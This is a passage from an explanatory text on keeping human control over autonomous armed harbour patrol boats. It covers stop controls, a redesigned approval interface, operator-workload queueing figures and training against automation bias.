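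A stop control for boats needs more care, since a stopped boat drifts. The harbour interface could have one control that makes every boat hold fire and another that stops a chosen boat. No boat could reject the order to hold fire, but a boat could delay stopping for a few seconds, only for reasons listed in advance.

This recommendation rests on engineering practice, and a navy can test it by freezing the main software during a trial, pressing both controls, and measuring how many boats obey and how quickly. It should repeat the trial with a jammer running. A second radio costs money and needs regular tests, since a stop channel that nobody has used for a year may not work.

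### The harbour interface, before and after

The redesign below applies these choices to four parts of the patrol: the ticket that sends boat 7, the request to fire on the motorboat, the activity feed at 97 seconds, and the rule that led to the fishing crew being killed.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Investigate track 31 at 15 m/s, keep 200 m away, expire after 10 minutes | Adds the commander's reason: "Keep attackers out without hurting anyone else." Stop and report if the vessel loses power or anyone is in the water. Expires at 300 s, when the motorboat would reach the line |
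| Approval | "Hostile craft, 95%." One click approves; refusing requires a reason | The operator describes what is in the picture before the label appears. The screen then shows the age of the picture and label, the result of the hail, and the choices "hail again", "block", "wait" and "fire". Firing requires a reason. No answer means no shot. Permission covers track 31 for 30 s and ends if it turns away or the link fails |
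| Feed | "Boat 6: Radar offline", third in a list of five entries | "Unwatched gap between boats 6 and 7. Boat 7 needs 1 minute to return. Send boat 5?" The warning stays at the top until somebody deals with it |
| Rule | With the link lost, fire on an unidentified vessel that crosses the line at more than 7 m/s after two hails | With the link lost, never fire. Follow the vessel at 200 m, keep a light on it and report when the link returns. Ends at dawn unless the commander renews it |

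The new ticket works only if boat 7's program doesn't skip the new instruction, so the navy should mark the field as compulsory and program each boat to reject a ticket it can't follow. At first, some boats would reject orders they used to accept, and the operator would lose a few seconds finding another boat. That delay is better than sending a boat that ignores a swimmer.

The extra choices and the order in which things appear account for most of the improvement in the approval step. Boardman and McNeish count freedom of choice as one of six dimensions of control, and it is the one most obviously missing from "approve or reject". The operator can now hail the boat again without first rejecting a strike. But the description the operator must give depends on the quality of the picture, and at night both "can't tell" and "fishing boat" may be guesses.

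The software can combine two events into a warning like the new feed entry only if somebody has programmed it to. A navy that relies on the pinned warning needs to know which combinations of faults the software can't recognise, and to keep the full list available.

Under the new rule, the patrol boat would not have fired on the fishing crew. It might still have cut across their bow, because rule 2 is unchanged, and the other boats would still have crowded the harbour entrance under rule 1. The new rule also gives less protection against an attacker with a jammer, so a floating barrier or a crewed guard boat would have to make up the difference.

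### When good choices get in each other's way

Each added check leaves the operator less time for other requests. In the earlier queueing example, an operator handling 96 requests an hour was busy 80% of the time. If a designer adds a ten-second check to every 30-second request, the operator has 3,840 seconds of work in each 3,600-second hour, so the queue keeps growing.

If the designer adds a 30-second check to only the six requests an hour that could lead to force, the same formula gives an average wait of about three minutes, up from two. If the boats also handle 36 routine matters an hour themselves, such as small changes of course, the total drops to 60 requests an hour and the average wait falls to about 40 seconds, even with the six longer checks.

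| Design | Requests an hour | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 96 | 80% | 2 min |
| 10 s added to every request | 96 | 107% | Keeps growing |
| 30 s added to six requests | 96 | 85% | 3 min |
| 30 s added to six requests, routine matters automated | 60 | 55% | 40 s |

Giving the machine more freedom to steer can therefore give the operator more control over the gun. This addresses the concern of the TNO soldiers, who didn't want to approve many of the robot's actions. The choice of which decisions count as routine also becomes important, because sending boat 9 across the rowing club's water once looked routine.

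The same conflict occurs within a single decision to fire. In the original timeline, the operator has a minute to spare after consulting the commander about the motorboat. Requiring a 20-second description and a 30-second check by a second officer leaves ten seconds. If boat 2 then needs a minute of attention, the decision comes too late and the gun stays locked.

Doing the work in parallel saves time. If the motorboat doesn't answer the hail, the interface can call the commander and show the second officer the picture while the operator is still studying it. The operator needs 30 seconds to understand the situation and 20 to describe it, which fits within the 60 seconds it takes to reach the commander. After another 60 seconds of discussion, 90 of the 210 seconds remain. Even if boat 2 takes up the operator's first minute, 40 seconds are left. The second officer's check also becomes more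 independent, because it happens before the operator has said anything. But the commander will now be called every time a fisherman ignores the hail, and after enough of these calls may answer more slowly.

Expiry times can defeat checks that require two approvals. A 30-second permission that starts when the operator approves could run out before the commander agrees. The 30 seconds should start at the last approval, provided that the information behind the decision is still recent.

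### What a screen cannot supply

Operators who have never seen the software fail have little reason to look for failures. Just warning Mosier's crews about automation bias made no difference, but experiencing failures may help. In 2008 Elin Bahner and two colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered some of the program's mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The AutoPractices Project also recommends practice with ambiguous cases and outright failures. The harbour's operators would therefore practise with scenarios in which boat 7 reports "executing" but doesn't move, or in which a craft reported as hostile is carrying a family and has a broken engine.

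Airports keep up this kind of practice during real work by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. A navy could plant bad proposals in the same way on quiet nights and record how many the operator rejects. It would have to ensure that approving one could never fire a gun. Operators also need to know that the navy does this, and to be sure that they won't dismiss a real swimmer as a drill.

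Staffing determines whether the designed pauses happen in practice. The independent check requires a second officer who is awake, trained and not already supervising another twelve boats. The AutoPractices Project suggests designing software around users' stress and fatigue, but there must still be someone on the roster to relieve an exhausted operator.

The commander's choices affect the tempo more than the interface design does. If the patrol hails contacts 400 metres further out, the operator gains 40 seconds to assess a motorboat approaching at 10 metres per second. A buoyed channel can slow legitimate traffic and make a fast approach stand out. The commander can also close the approach to small boats at night, which inconveniences fishermen but leaves the operator with fewer unknown boats to assess. When none of this is possible and contacts keep arriving faster than people can examine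 them, the commander can withdraw some of the patrol boats.
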